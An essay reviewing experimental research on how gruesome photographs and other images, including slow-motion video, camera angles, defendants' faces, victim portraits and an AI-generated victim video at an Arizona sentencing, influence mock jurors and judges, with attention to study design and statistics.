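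*The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions* (Bean, 2020), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, reports two more recent experiments that give a better idea of what a small effect means. Bean preregistered both, putting the plan on record before collecting any data. Participants recruited online watched a 27-minute video of a trial in which a man was accused of cutting his wife's throat. The defense argued that she had killed herself. All participants heard a pathologist describe the injuries, but only some saw autopsy photographs.

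In the first experiment, 446 participants saw either no autopsy photograph or a single one. One group saw it for a total of 30 seconds, beginning with the prosecutor's opening statement. A second group also saw it for a total of 30 seconds, ending with the closing statement, and a third saw it for about six minutes spread across the trial. The share voting guilty was 48.2 percent without the photograph, 45.8 percent in the early group, 51.9 percent in the late group and 50.0 percent in the six-minute group. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

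Bean suspected one photograph was too few, because earlier experiments with the same trial had used four. In the second experiment, 613 participants saw no autopsy photograph, one, or four. Total viewing time was the same for one photograph as for four, just under three minutes. The share who voted guilty was 44.4 percent with no photograph, 53.5 percent with one and 57.7 percent with four. The difference between four photographs and none was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The difference between one and none fell just short of significance.

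Photographs may have a modest effect in this case, which one experiment overestimated and the other underestimated by chance. That is a simpler explanation than that several photographs prejudice jurors and a single one does not. Bean found no significant difference between one photograph and four, and the effect of a single photograph was quite different in the two experiments. A rough pooling of both experiments, which treats any number of photographs alike, puts the increase at about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 7 points in each direction.

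The comparison groups in Bean's second experiment also saw some pictures. One attention check asked whether participants remembered photographs from a locksmith's testimony. In the guardrail experiment, everyone saw neutral photographs of the car and the guardrail. If having any photograph accounts for much of the effect, that could help explain why these experiments found smaller differences than the one whose comparison group had only text.

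Even a 7-point increase might not be entirely due to prejudice. The parties in Bean's trial disagreed about whether the woman had been murdered or had killed herself, and the photographs showed a deep wound in her throat. Participants may have thought she could not have inflicted it on herself. The pathologist testified about the injuries, but a photograph may show a wound's depth and angle better than words.

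### Experiments that found no effect

Nemeth's dissertation reports two more experiments, both based on a simulated death-penalty trial. In the first, participants saw highly gruesome, mildly gruesome or control photographs, and the testimony was either mildly or highly gruesome. Neither the photographs nor the testimony affected verdicts or sentences. But when Nemeth asked participants how gruesome the evidence was, as a manipulation check, the groups' answers did not differ reliably. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the theory, because participants may never have experienced the intended difference in gruesomeness.

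In the second, more informative experiment, some participants saw mildly gruesome photographs, others saw highly gruesome ones, and separate groups underwent a procedure meant to make them angry or sad. Neither the photographs nor the emotions affected verdicts. However, participants who saw the highly gruesome photographs were more likely to choose a death sentence than those who saw the milder ones.

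Bean's first experiment also found an effect on punishment but not on verdicts. Participants were asked to assume that the man was guilty and suggest a sentence. Those who saw the photograph for six minutes suggested an average of 92 years, compared with 71 years among those who never saw it. The second experiment found a change in verdicts but no significant effect on sentences. Gruesome photographs may affect punishment more readily than verdicts in some cases, but the evidence shows no consistent pattern.

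Other experiments that found no effect on verdicts also have limitations. Van Doorn and colleagues report that the 532 American students in an experiment by Edwards and Mottarella did not find the images particularly gruesome. Cush and Goodman-Delahunty compared gruesome with neutral photographs among 108 Australian school teachers and found no direct effect on verdicts. Thompson and Dennison gave 128 Australian students a written murder case with or without graphic descriptions of the violence. Verdicts did not change, and students who already leaned toward the defense demanded more proof after reading the graphic version. That experiment used no photographs, so it is mostly evidence that gruesome wording has little effect.

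Sample size matters for all of these results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the conviction rate from 45 to 55 percent, researchers need almost 400 people in each group. With 50 per group, they have that chance only if the true increase is more than 25 points. Most of the nine experiments that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 50 people per group. A null result from an experiment that small therefore doesn't rule out a 10-point increase, which would matter to defendants.

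Small samples also make positive results overstate the effect. If the true effect is 7 points, a small experiment can reach statistical significance only when chance makes the measured effect several times larger. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, and the null results of Nemeth and Bean both come from student theses. The dramatic early figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

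### From mock jurors to real trials

Six of the nine experiments in the 2025 review used convenience samples, mostly students. Van Doorn and colleagues treat the samples in the other three, one by Perez and two by Salerno, as representative, but those participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They are more varied than a psychology class, but unlike jurors, who are summoned, they volunteered.

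Bean's participants also had to acknowledge in advance that they might see graphic images from a real murder. Ethics rules make such warnings hard to avoid, but people who find these images unbearable can decline to take part, so experiments may leave out some of the people a photograph would affect most. Excluding participants afterward could bias the results in the opposite direction. Bean removed 27 percent of participants from the first experiment and 17 percent from the second for failing checks, including one on whether they remembered seeing autopsy photographs. Someone who forgot the photographs was probably not much affected by them, but would remain on a real jury.

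The mock trials are much shorter than real ones. Many participants read a summary, and even Bean's video lasted less than half an hour. In a real trial, jurors may hear days of testimony after they see a photograph, which could weaken its influence. But van Doorn and colleagues think mock-jury experiments probably underestimate the influence of emotion, because filling in a questionnaire is very different from deciding what happens to a defendant. That is plausible, but responsibility could also make jurors more careful, and none of these experiments can show which effect is stronger.

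Researchers also tend to choose close cases. Bean's video usually divides participants about evenly, which makes it easier for a photograph to change votes. The dissertation on gruesome evidence and emotion suggests that gruesome material raises estimates of guilt especially when the other evidence is weak. If so, the experiments exaggerate the effect for an average prosecution but may describe close cases fairly well. This somewhat supports appellate courts that call an improper photograph harmless when the rest of the evidence is overwhelming. It would also mean that photographs are most harmful when a wrongful conviction is already a serious possibility.

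The participants in most of these experiments gave their verdicts alone, while real jurors deliberate. Van Doorn and colleagues note that discussion might encourage jurors to reason more carefully, or that jurors might cling to their first impressions. Deliberation could enlarge a small effect. Suppose photographs raise each juror's chance of initially favoring conviction from 45 to 52 percent. The chance that at least seven of twelve jurors initially favor conviction then rises from 26 to 44 percent. If the initial majority usually prevails, a 7-point effect on individuals becomes an 18-point effect on juries. If discussion instead leads jurors to disregard the photographs, the effect might disappear.

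There is very little evidence about professional judges. None of the nine experiments in the 2025 review tested them, and all nine took place in countries with some form of jury trial. The closest evidence comes from a study of forensic psychologists and lay people. In *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Forensic Judgments*, Phalen (2018) asked both groups whether a defendant was competent to stand trial and whether the defendant had been legally insane. Gruesome photographs did not sway either group.

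The untrained participants were not swayed either, so the finding does not show that professional training protects people from gruesome photographs. A picture of a wound may influence judgments of competency and sanity less than judgments of guilt. A judge who claims to disregard such a picture may be right, but so far the only evidence is the judge's own experience.

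## How disgust and anger change the weighing of other evidence

Psychologists who think gruesome photographs prejudice jurors usually propose a chain of causes. A juror in the guardrail case sees the severed leg, feels disgusted and wants somebody to answer for the injury. The juror then finds the plaintiff's expert a little more convincing and the company's expert a little less, and decides for the plaintiff. Throughout, the juror may sincerely believe they are only weighing the evidence.

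Several experiments have found that gruesome photographs cause disgust, but it is much less clear that this disgust changes how people weigh the other evidence.

### Three theories of emotion and blame

The psychologist Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model describes two ways a feeling can influence a judgment. People may treat the feeling as information, so that a juror who feels sick at a photograph mistakes the sickness for a sense of the defendant's guilt. Or the feeling may change what they notice and remember, and how they interpret it. Van Doorn and colleagues explain that, under this model, feelings should matter less when people know exactly what information they need, and more when the judgment is open-ended. Deciding which witnesses to believe is fairly open-ended, so feelings should matter more there.

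In Mark Alicke's culpable control model, someone who feels bad about a harmful event wants to blame a person for it, and so looks for evidence that justifies the blame and discounts evidence that doesn't. This should make little difference when the proof of guilt is overwhelming, and more when it is ambiguous.

Both models predict that bad feelings in general will push jurors toward blame. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's appraisal tendency theory predicts that different emotions will have different effects, because each comes with its own view of the situation. Anger comes with certainty and a sense that someone is at fault, so angry people think less carefully and want to punish. Disgust also comes with certainty, while fear and sadness come with uncertainty, which tends to make people more careful. Bandes and Salerno (2015), in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, add that sadness brings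 a sense of helplessness, which does not encourage people to act. On this theory, a photograph that angers or disgusts jurors should help the prosecution, but one that saddens them may not.

### Jurors who respond less to a strong defense

Salerno's *Seeing red* (2017) reports two experiments based on a real Australian case in which a man was accused of murdering his wife. In the first, all 193 online participants read descriptions of the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs. Some also saw gruesome photographs of the victim, either in color or in black and white. The color photographs caused more disgust, and disgusted participants were more likely to convict. Participants who saw the color photographs were 2.5 times more likely to convict than those who saw only the neutral ones, according to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017), which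 mistakenly describes the comparison group as having seen no photographs. Since both groups saw photographs, it is more likely that the gore mattered and not just the presence of pictures.

The effect was stronger in people who were more aware of their bodily sensations. That fits the affect infusion model, since someone who notices nausea more readily is more likely to use it as information.

In the second experiment, Salerno also varied whether the 354 participants read a weak or a strong defense case. Among those who saw no gruesome photographs, people who read the strong defense rated the defense evidence as stronger and were less likely to convict. The strength of the defense made significantly less difference to people who saw the color photographs.

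This is better evidence of prejudice than a higher conviction rate, which could be justified if a picture of a wound shows something about how the victim died. Even then, the picture should not make a good alibi seem as weak as a bad one.

Suppose a juror would put the odds of guilt at 2 to 1 after a weak defense and 1 to 2 after a strong one. The odds are then a quarter as high after the strong defense as after the weak one. If a photograph is real evidence of guilt with a likelihood ratio of 2, it doubles both figures, to 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the odds after the strong defense are still a quarter as high. If the odds instead become 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, the juror is giving the strength of the defense much less weight. Information about the wound cannot explain that change unless the wound bears on the defense itself, as it would if the defense claimed suicide.

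The comparison can mislead researchers who look only at percentages. A photograph with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 20 to 1 with the weak defense (95 percent) and 5 to 1 with the strong one (83 percent). The gap between them would shrink from 33 points to 12 even though the juror still gave the defense its full weight. Salerno's participants also rated the strength of the defense evidence directly, which makes this arithmetic a less likely explanation for the results.

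Some details fit the disgust explanation poorly. *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, CONCEPT Professional Training's summary of the research, reports that the loss of sensitivity appeared only among participants with relatively high bodily awareness. The others responded to a strong defense whichever photographs they saw. Among the more aware participants, black-and-white photographs also reduced sensitivity, even though removing the color had eliminated the effect on disgust. Those pictures may have caused some disgust that the questions missed, or something other than disgust may have made people discount the defense.

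### Ten inferences unrelated to the leg

The photograph in the guardrail experiment proved almost nothing about fault, so Salerno and Phalen could test whether it affected how participants judged unrelated evidence. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with five inferences from the plaintiff's evidence and five from the company's. None of these inferences concerned the leg, so the photograph should not have changed the ratings.

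Salerno and Phalen estimated the chain one step at a time:

| Step | Through the plaintiff's inferences | Through the company's inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph to disgust | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Disgust to agreement | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| Agreement to a verdict for the plaintiff | 2.24 | −2.76 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.76) | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.62) |

The photograph raised disgust by about half a point on a five-point scale. Each extra point of disgust went with 0.35 points more agreement with the plaintiff's inferences and 0.19 points less with the company's. The indirect effect is the part of the photograph's statistical effect on the verdict that runs through these steps, and it is roughly the product of the effects at each step. Both indirect effects are statistically significant, since neither interval includes zero. If they are on the logarithmic scale researchers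 normally use for yes-or-no outcomes, they correspond to multiplying the odds of a plaintiff's verdict by about 1.4 and 1.3.

Yet people who saw the photograph were not significantly more likely to find the company liable. The reported p-value was 0.43, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference that large, and the reported test statistic implies an even higher value, about 0.74. Among participants who found for the plaintiff, the average award was lower with the photograph (about $6.0 million) than without it ($7.1 million), but that difference could also be due to chance.

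Several explanations could reconcile the significant indirect effects with the unchanged verdicts. The photograph may have had an effect too small to detect among the other differences between jurors. Salerno and Phalen note that civil experiments have found clearer effects with pictures of a young victim's whole body than of an injured hand or leg. The photograph may also have put off some jurors who felt that the plaintiff's lawyer was manipulating them, which canceled out its effect on others. Or the disgust may not have changed anyone's verdict.

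### Why mediation does not prove causation

The analysis in the table is called mediation analysis. Salerno and Phalen assigned the photograph at random, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the extra disgust. But they did not assign the disgust, and people who felt more of it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their verdicts.

Participants who already distrusted large companies might be more disgusted by an injury that a company's product caused, and also more inclined to believe the plaintiff. Suppose they were, and the photograph only added 0.48 points to everyone's disgust. The analysis would still multiply 0.48 by 0.35 and attribute a 0.17-point rise in agreement to the photograph, even though the photograph had changed nobody's mind about the evidence. Verdicts would be the same with and without the photograph, which is close to what Salerno and Phalen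 found.

A simple check would test whether people who saw the photograph agreed more with the plaintiff's inferences than people who didn't, regardless of how disgusted they felt. Random assignment would make that comparison fair. The article instead reports the paths through disgust.

The order of the questions is another problem. Salerno and Phalen list the verdict first among their measures and the emotions last. If participants answered in that order, someone who had just found the company liable might have remembered feeling more disgusted than they had, or agreed with the plaintiff's claims to stay consistent. One of the ten inferences, that the company knew a guardrail component was unsafe, is also almost the same question as the verdict, so I would expect agreement with it to predict a verdict for the plaintiff.

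People who felt more anger, fear, sadness or sympathy were also more likely to find for the plaintiff, although the photograph did not significantly raise any of these emotions. Perhaps people who react strongly to injuries tend to favor injured people with or without a photograph.

*Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 2,041 participants who read civil cases about a missed diagnosis, an insurance claim and a genetic test. Participants who felt more resentment, outrage and disgust toward the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence on matters unrelated to the defendant's behavior, such as how many years a widow had lost with her husband. Because the researchers measured these emotions without manipulating them, they cannot say whether the emotions or the judgments of the evidence came first. They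 favor the view that jurors' feelings, judgments of the evidence and verdicts adjust to one another until they are consistent. For example, a juror might become angry because the evidence looks damning, and the anger might then make it look worse.

Experiments that directly change people's feelings give better evidence of cause. Salerno and Phalen cite one in which people who had been made angry about something irrelevant judged the same act to be more intentional. Phalen and colleagues describe another in which mock jurors became more likely to find a defendant innocent after learning sympathetic facts about her, such as that a drunk driver had killed her brother. These experiments concern anger and sympathy, but gruesome photographs most reliably cause disgust. The evidence that unrelated disgust makes people judge others more harshly is weaker. Landy and Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis found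 only a small average effect, which disappeared after a correction for unpublished null results.

Salerno's second murder experiment provides stronger evidence on this point than the guardrail experiment, because it randomized both who saw the photographs and who read the strong defense. The photographs probably did make some people respond less to the defense, whether or not disgust was the reason. Salerno and Phalen also mention work still in progress in 2020, in which photographs of a murder victim made mock jurors agree more with unrelated prosecution arguments and less with unrelated defense testimony. If that result holds up, it would be the most direct evidence that photographs change how jurors weigh other evidence.

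### Which emotions matter

The review by van Doorn and colleagues covers nine experiments, published between 1997 and 2017, that tested whether emotion explains the effect of gruesome evidence on guilty verdicts. It counts an emotion as a mediator when the evidence appears to affect verdicts through that emotion.

| Emotion | Experiments that tested it | Experiments that found mediation |
|---|---|---|
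| Disgust | 6 | 3 |
| Anger | 8 | 2 |
| Sadness | 6 | 2 |
| Fear | 6 | 1 |
| General negative feeling | 2 | 0 |

Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that disgust is the main emotion involved, because they consider the three positive experiments better than the three negative ones. Two of the positive experiments are Salerno's, which scored four out of five for quality, the highest in the review. The third, a dissertation by Perez about an aggravated assault, scored three, the same as Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, which found that disgust did not explain verdicts. Van Doorn and colleagues describe Perez's sample as adequate, but they marked it as too small in their quality scoring. Perez also found mediation through sadness and contempt, so that experiment does not single out disgust.

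The other studies were mostly weak. The oldest scored one out of five, and only Salerno's two met the review's standard for sample size. None of the five quality criteria covers whether participants reported their emotions before or after giving a verdict, so even a high score is little evidence that those emotions influenced the verdict.

The effect of anger depends partly on its target. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, anger at the defendant helped explain convictions, but anger at the crime did not. This makes sense, since a juror can be furious about a murder and still doubt that the police arrested the right person.

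Researchers disagree about which theory these findings support. Van Doorn and colleagues think they fit appraisal tendency theory better than the two broader models, which would predict a role for any strong negative emotion. Salerno reads the 2017 experiments as support for both broader models. The argument in van Doorn and colleagues' review has a gap, because a photograph can't influence jurors through an emotion it doesn't cause, even if that emotion strongly sways them. In both of Bean's experiments, anger was more closely correlated than disgust with how likely participants said they were to vote guilty, but the photographs did not significantly raise average anger. The review may mostly show that gore causes disgust more reliably than other emotions. Appraisal tendency theory also predicts an effect of anger, which most of the experiments did not find.

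Bean's results also cast doubt on a simple link from disgust to conviction. In the first experiment, people who saw the photograph for six minutes were 0.78 points more disgusted, on a five-point scale, than people who never saw it, but their conviction rate was less than 2 percentage points higher. In the second, four photographs raised disgust slightly less, by 0.66 points, but raised convictions by 13 percentage points. Chance could explain the mismatch, because the first comparison has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The second experiment also found that a single photograph had a significant indirect effect through disgust but did not significantly raise convictions overall. The guardrail experiment had the same combination of results.

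Jurors' own accounts are unlikely to show whether emotion affected their judgment. In one of the reviewed experiments, 86 percent of participants said they had not relied on emotion. Bandes and Salerno report that in Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff's experiment, mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs convicted more often than the others but rated themselves just as fair. They also cite research suggesting that emotions influence judgment most when people don't notice them. Salerno found stronger effects in people who are more aware of their bodies, but this may still be consistent with that research, because a juror can notice a churning stomach without realizing that it has affected his or her view of the defense.

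### A lower standard of proof

A photograph could also change a verdict by lowering the amount of proof a juror demands, even if it doesn't change how the juror reads any of the evidence. In 1991, Kassin and Garfield showed some mock jurors a crime scene video that included the murder victim. Bandes and Salerno report that the video lowered the jurors' standard for reasonable doubt and made them think the defendant was more likely to have committed the crime.

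Lempert's change in regret could lower the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Suppose a juror thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. To minimize expected regret, the juror should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91 percent. If a video of the victim makes acquitting a killer seem twice as bad, the threshold falls to 10/12, or 83 percent. A juror who is 85 percent sure of guilt would now convict instead of acquitting.

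That juror could give every defense witness exactly the right weight, so a test like Salerno's might miss the prejudice. To detect it, researchers need to ask mock jurors both how likely the defendant is to be guilty and how sure they must be to convict. Bean asked the first question. In the second experiment, four photographs raised the average estimate of the likelihood of guilt by about 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while guilty votes rose by 13 points. Some participants may have convicted on less proof. But opinion in this case was almost evenly divided, so a small rise in the estimates could have changed many votes without changing how much proof participants required.

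The standard may also move the other way, as it did among the defense-leaning students in Thompson and Dennison's experiment with gruesome wording.

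## Portraits, faces, camera angles and decorative photographs

Pictures can change verdicts without disgusting anyone. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment with a murder case, students who saw neutral photographs convicted about four times as often as those who saw none, although that comparison rests on very few votes. Psychologists have studied several other ways an image without gore can change a judgment, and the evidence for some of them is stronger than for disgust.

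### Photographs that make a claim seem true

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Newman, Garry, Bernstein and colleagues studied truthiness, the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for a gut feeling that something is true. They asked people to decide quickly whether claims were true, such as that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump. People were more likely to call a claim true when a related photograph appeared beside it. A photograph of a giraffe is equally likely to exist whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

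In another of their experiments, some people judged whether celebrities were alive and others judged whether the same celebrities were dead. When people didn't recognize a name, seeing a photograph of the celebrity at work made whichever claim they were judging seem truer, so the photographs did more than make the celebrities look alive. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect.

The usual explanation is that a picture makes a claim easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true. They may also search the picture for details that seem to support the claim. A juror who sees a photograph of a parking lot while a witness describes a fight there could do either.

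The effect is usually modest, but it has replicated several times. In a 2015 follow-up, *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, Newman and colleagues found that photographs made claims seem truer when each person saw some claims with pictures and some without. The difference disappeared when one group saw only illustrated claims and another saw only plain ones. A claim seems to benefit from being easier to picture than the claims around it.

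If this carries over to trials, pictures should matter most when only one side has them. A prosecutor might illustrate every step of the state's account while the defense relies on an alibi that nobody photographed. Derksen, Giroux and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to that situation in *Truthiness and law*. In both experiments, participants read short accounts of people witnessing crimes and rated the witnesses as more credible when a related but uninformative photograph accompanied the account. They did not give verdicts, so the size of any effect on convictions is unknown.

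### Slow motion and intent

In 2009 a Philadelphia jury convicted John Lewis of first-degree murder for shooting a police officer during a robbery. The jurors had watched surveillance video of the shooting in slow motion. Lewis admitted firing but said it was a reflex, so the case depended on whether he had formed an intent to kill in the moments before. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the slow-motion video had made those moments look longer than they were, but the court rejected the argument.

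*Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants, who watched footage of a real killing or of violent contact in professional football, either at normal speed or slowed down. Those who saw the slow version judged the action to be more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. They felt this even when they knew how much time had really passed.

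When the researchers simulated juries from the individual answers, slow motion made it more than three times as likely that all twelve jurors would start out in favor of a first-degree murder conviction. The effect on any one juror was smaller. If each juror's chance of favoring conviction rose from 70 to 77 percent, for example, the chance that all twelve favored it would roughly triple, from 1.4 to 4.3 percent.

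In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, showing people the video at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. Slow motion may also bias experienced viewers. Spitz and colleagues (2018) found that elite soccer referees chose harsher punishments for fouls they saw in slow motion, although they were about equally accurate at both speeds in deciding whether there had been a foul.

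Slow-motion video is harder to dismiss than a decorative photograph because it can show something relevant that normal speed hides, such as whether one person reached for a gun before or after the other moved. A judge could reasonably admit it to establish that order of events. But jurors who see it for that purpose also get a false impression of how much time there was to think.

### Where the camera points

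Police often record interrogations with the camera on the suspect alone. G. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues have studied the consequences since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, they filmed the same confession from several positions, so that viewers saw mainly the suspect, mainly the detective, or both equally. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect were more likely to think the confession was voluntary, and in simulated trials the camera position also affected verdicts.

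Lassiter's explanation is that people attribute events to whoever they can see most clearly. If the suspect fills the screen, viewers tend to see the suspect as the source of the confession and can easily overlook pressure from the detective. A camera on the suspect may also leave out relevant evidence, such as a detective leaning across the table. Under either explanation, the remedy is to place the camera so that it shows both people equally, which police in New Zealand adopted as policy.

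The effect has appeared in many experiments, mostly from Lassiter's group. It is also one of the few image effects tested on professionals. In *Evaluating Videotaped Confessions* (2007), Lassiter, Diamond and colleagues found it among trial judges and police officers as well as lay people. The result for judges matters because a judge usually decides whether a confession was voluntary before a jury hears it. The finding weakens any general claim that legal training protects people from images, although nobody has shown that gruesome photographs affect judges similarly.

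Racial stereotypes may have an effect similar to that of camera angle. Ratcliff, Lassiter and colleagues (2010) found that White participants judged confessions by minority suspects to be more voluntary than confessions by White suspects, even when the camera showed the suspect and the detective equally. Suspects of another race may have stood out to these viewers regardless of the camera angle.

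### Faces that look untrustworthy

People judge a stranger's character from the face almost at once, and they tend to agree with one another even when they are wrong. Wilson and Rule (2015), in *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, tested whether such judgments were associated with death sentences. Raters looked at photographs of 742 men convicted of murder in Florida, some sentenced to death and others to life in prison, and judged how trustworthy each man looked without knowing his sentence. On average, the men on death row looked slightly less trustworthy to the raters.

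To test whether the faces revealed something true about the men, Wilson and Rule repeated the comparison with men who had been wrongly convicted and later cleared. Those sentenced to death again looked less trustworthy than those given lesser sentences, so actual guilt cannot explain the pattern.

But neither comparison shows that the faces caused the sentences. The men sentenced to death may have stood trial for worse crimes or had worse lawyers, and either could be linked to appearance through poverty or ill health. The raters also saw prison photographs, whereas the jurors and judges had seen the men in court. Kramer and Gardner questioned the finding in a 2020 comment. Even if the finding holds, the average difference between the groups was small and would be a poor guide to any one man's sentence.

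Experiments provide better evidence of causation. Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues gave participants short criminal cases with photographs of the defendants (*Can we reduce facial biases?*, 2020). Participants found defendants with untrustworthy-looking faces guilty more often. Teaching people about this bias weakened their belief that faces reveal character but did not reduce the effect on their verdicts. But the cases contained far less evidence than a trial, which probably increased the influence of the faces.

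Impressions also depend on the particular photograph. *Lookism* (Gulati, Lepri and Oliver, 2024), a paper on appearance bias in people and computer vision, describes a study in which 2,748 people rated faces with and without a digital beauty filter. The filter made the person look more attractive in all but 3 percent of the images. Attractiveness was correlated with perceived trustworthiness, though less strongly after filtering. An unflattering booking photograph in a case file may therefore give a worse impression of a defendant than meeting them in person would.

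### The victim before and after death

Some state laws let prosecutors show jurors a portrait of a murder victim when alive, and jurors may see it alongside the autopsy photographs. *White Mock Jurors’ Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* (Phalen, Salerno and colleagues, 2023) tested such portraits alone and with gruesome photographs. Its 1,261 White participants watched a trial video with the same story as Bean's, in which a wife's death was either murder or suicide. Participants saw three photographs of the victim alive, three of her body, all six, or none. The researchers also varied whether the descriptions and photographs presented her as White, Black or Latina.

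The shares voting guilty were:

| Photographs of the victim | White victim | Black victim | Latina victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Alive only | 52.4% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Dead only | 55.6% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| Both | 52.1% | 46.0% | 56.8% |

Portraits alone had no significant effect on participants' emotions, whatever the victim's race. Gruesome photographs alone significantly increased anger and disgust when the victim was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. People who felt more anger and disgust were more likely to convict. Half the participants gave their verdict before reporting their emotions and half gave it afterward. The order made no significant difference, which answers one objection to the guardrail experiment, but the emotions were still not assigned at random.

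Phalen and colleagues conclude that White jurors feel these emotions selectively, but the averages are also consistent with a less troubling explanation. On a five-point scale, anger and disgust averaged 2.37 without photographs and 2.95 with gruesome ones when the victim was White, compared with 2.64 and 2.87 when she was Black. Participants who saw the gruesome photographs were almost equally angry and disgusted in both cases. The increase was smaller for the Black victim mainly because participants who saw no photographs of her already reported more of these emotions, possibly by chance. Her photographs were also less natural, because the researchers used the same autopsy pictures for both victims and digitally darkened the skin in hers.

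The evidence on verdicts is even weaker. Gruesome photographs alone raised the conviction rate by about 10 percentage points when the victim was White, 13 when she was Latina and 1 when she was Black, but each figure has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The experiment was large overall, but each group had only about 100 people.

The study also found that seeing both portraits and autopsy photographs, rather than only portraits, made participants more sympathetic to the White victim, and that this sympathy was associated with slightly more convictions. The indirect effect was tiny (0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.12). Because the comparison was with portraits alone, it does not show that adding portraits to autopsy photographs increases convictions. In the raw figures, participants convicted less often after seeing both kinds than after seeing only autopsy photographs, for all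 three victims.

Across all groups, 51.4 percent of participants who saw portraits convicted, compared with 53.5 percent of those who did not. This is somewhat reassuring for judges in states that admit portraits, but the pictures showed volunteers smiling for the researchers. A real family's snapshots, shown while the family sits in the courtroom, might affect jurors more.

### The AI video of Christopher Pelkey

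In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reported that ten people spoke on Pelkey's behalf at the sentencing hearing for manslaughter on May 1, 2025, and that nearly 50 had written to the judge. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed the court, using a script she had written. The likeness first said that it was made with AI, then forgave Horcasitas and said that in another life the two men could have been friends.

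Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI," and called the forgiveness genuine. He noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence but added, "I didn’t hear him asking for the maximum sentence," according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Lang then imposed the maximum, ten and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defense for seven.

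WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* reports that Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem with the hearing, because the audience was a judge and the video was not formally evidence.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. His lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so the court reviewed the sentence only for fundamental error. It accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented Wales's imagined statements as coming from Pelkey (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). The state had argued that the words reflected what a close relative sincerely believed Pelkey would have said. The court answered that the video removed the distinction between that belief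 and Pelkey's own voice, and that no disclaimer could fix this.

The court compared the video with photographs from an earlier capital case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded something that happened. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, quotes the court's conclusion that the video "does not reflect actual events".

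It is unclear whether the video made the sentence longer or shorter. Pelkey's likeness expressed forgiveness, yet the judge imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. The video may have made Pelkey seem so admirable that killing him deserved a longer sentence, or the judge may have chosen the maximum anyway. The court admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, but it had no doubt that the video played a role, since the judge had praised it from the bench. The usual presumption that judges can set such material aside is hard to maintain when the judge has publicly relied on it.

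Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. This would be close to the comparison researchers want, the same script without the image, except that the judge has already seen the video.

Federal rule-makers have not settled how courts should handle AI-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that resembles an expert's opinion. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee responsible sent it back for further study in June 2026, along with the separate problem of deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule would not have helped Horcasitas, because the video offered no expert analysis and the federal rules do not bind Arizona's courts and mostly do not apply to sentencing hearings.

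### Why one remedy will not fit

All these images can influence someone who sincerely tries to judge the case on its facts, but in different ways and not always in favor of the same side.

| Image | Probable route | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative photograph | The claim is easier to imagine | Whichever side illustrates its claims |
| Slow-motion video | The person seems to have had more time | Usually the prosecution |
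| Recording of the suspect alone | The suspect seems to be in control | The prosecution |
| Defendant's face | A stereotype about character | Depends on the face |
| Portrait of the victim | Sympathy, though the evidence is weak | Probably the prosecution |
| AI video of the victim | Invented words seem to be the victim's own | Depends on the script |

Judges who worry about gruesome photographs often consider cropping them, printing them in black and white or showing fewer of them. Those measures might reduce disgust, but they would not make an interrogation look more coercive or make the time before a shooting seem shorter. Any of the first four images in the table may influence a juror who reports no strong feelings, so an experimenter who measures only disgust could miss the effect.

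## When a strong reaction to an image is bias and when it is moral insight

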